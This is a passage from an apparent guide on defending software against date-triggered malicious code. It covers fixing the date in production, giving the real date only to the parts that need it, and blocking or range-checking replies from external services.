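Some programs never need the real date, such as an agent's script that converts files or totals the invoices for March. A firm can run such a script in production with the same fixed date it used in the tests, so that a branch triggered only by a later date never runs. The WebAssembly hosts described earlier can supply this fixed date.

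This protects the firm only while the date stays the same. If someone moves the clock forward each month so that the bills have the right date, the script could reach a new branch. The firm should therefore test each new date before using it. A fixed date also can't stop code that is already active. Sharp7Extend would keep crashing the program as long as the clock showed a date before 6 June 2028.

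Many programs need the real date. A service that calculates late fees has to check whether an invoice is overdue, and one that makes secure connections has to reject expired certificates. A developer can still limit the date's effect on the program by giving the real date only to the parts that need it.

None of these methods covers code whose behaviour depends on a reply from an external service. Suppose `late_fee` got its percentage from a web service that returned 2 today and 30 next year. A test run today would get 2 on every simulated date, because changing the local clock doesn't change what the service sends. A malicious package could also wait for a particular reply before running its payload, so its code wouldn't need to contain a date.

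If the program doesn't need the network, blocking access in production prevents this. If it needs only a percentage from the network, the separate fetching program suggested earlier can also reject any number outside the range the contract allows. A reviewer can test every whole percentage from 0 to 100, but not every free-text reply a service could send.
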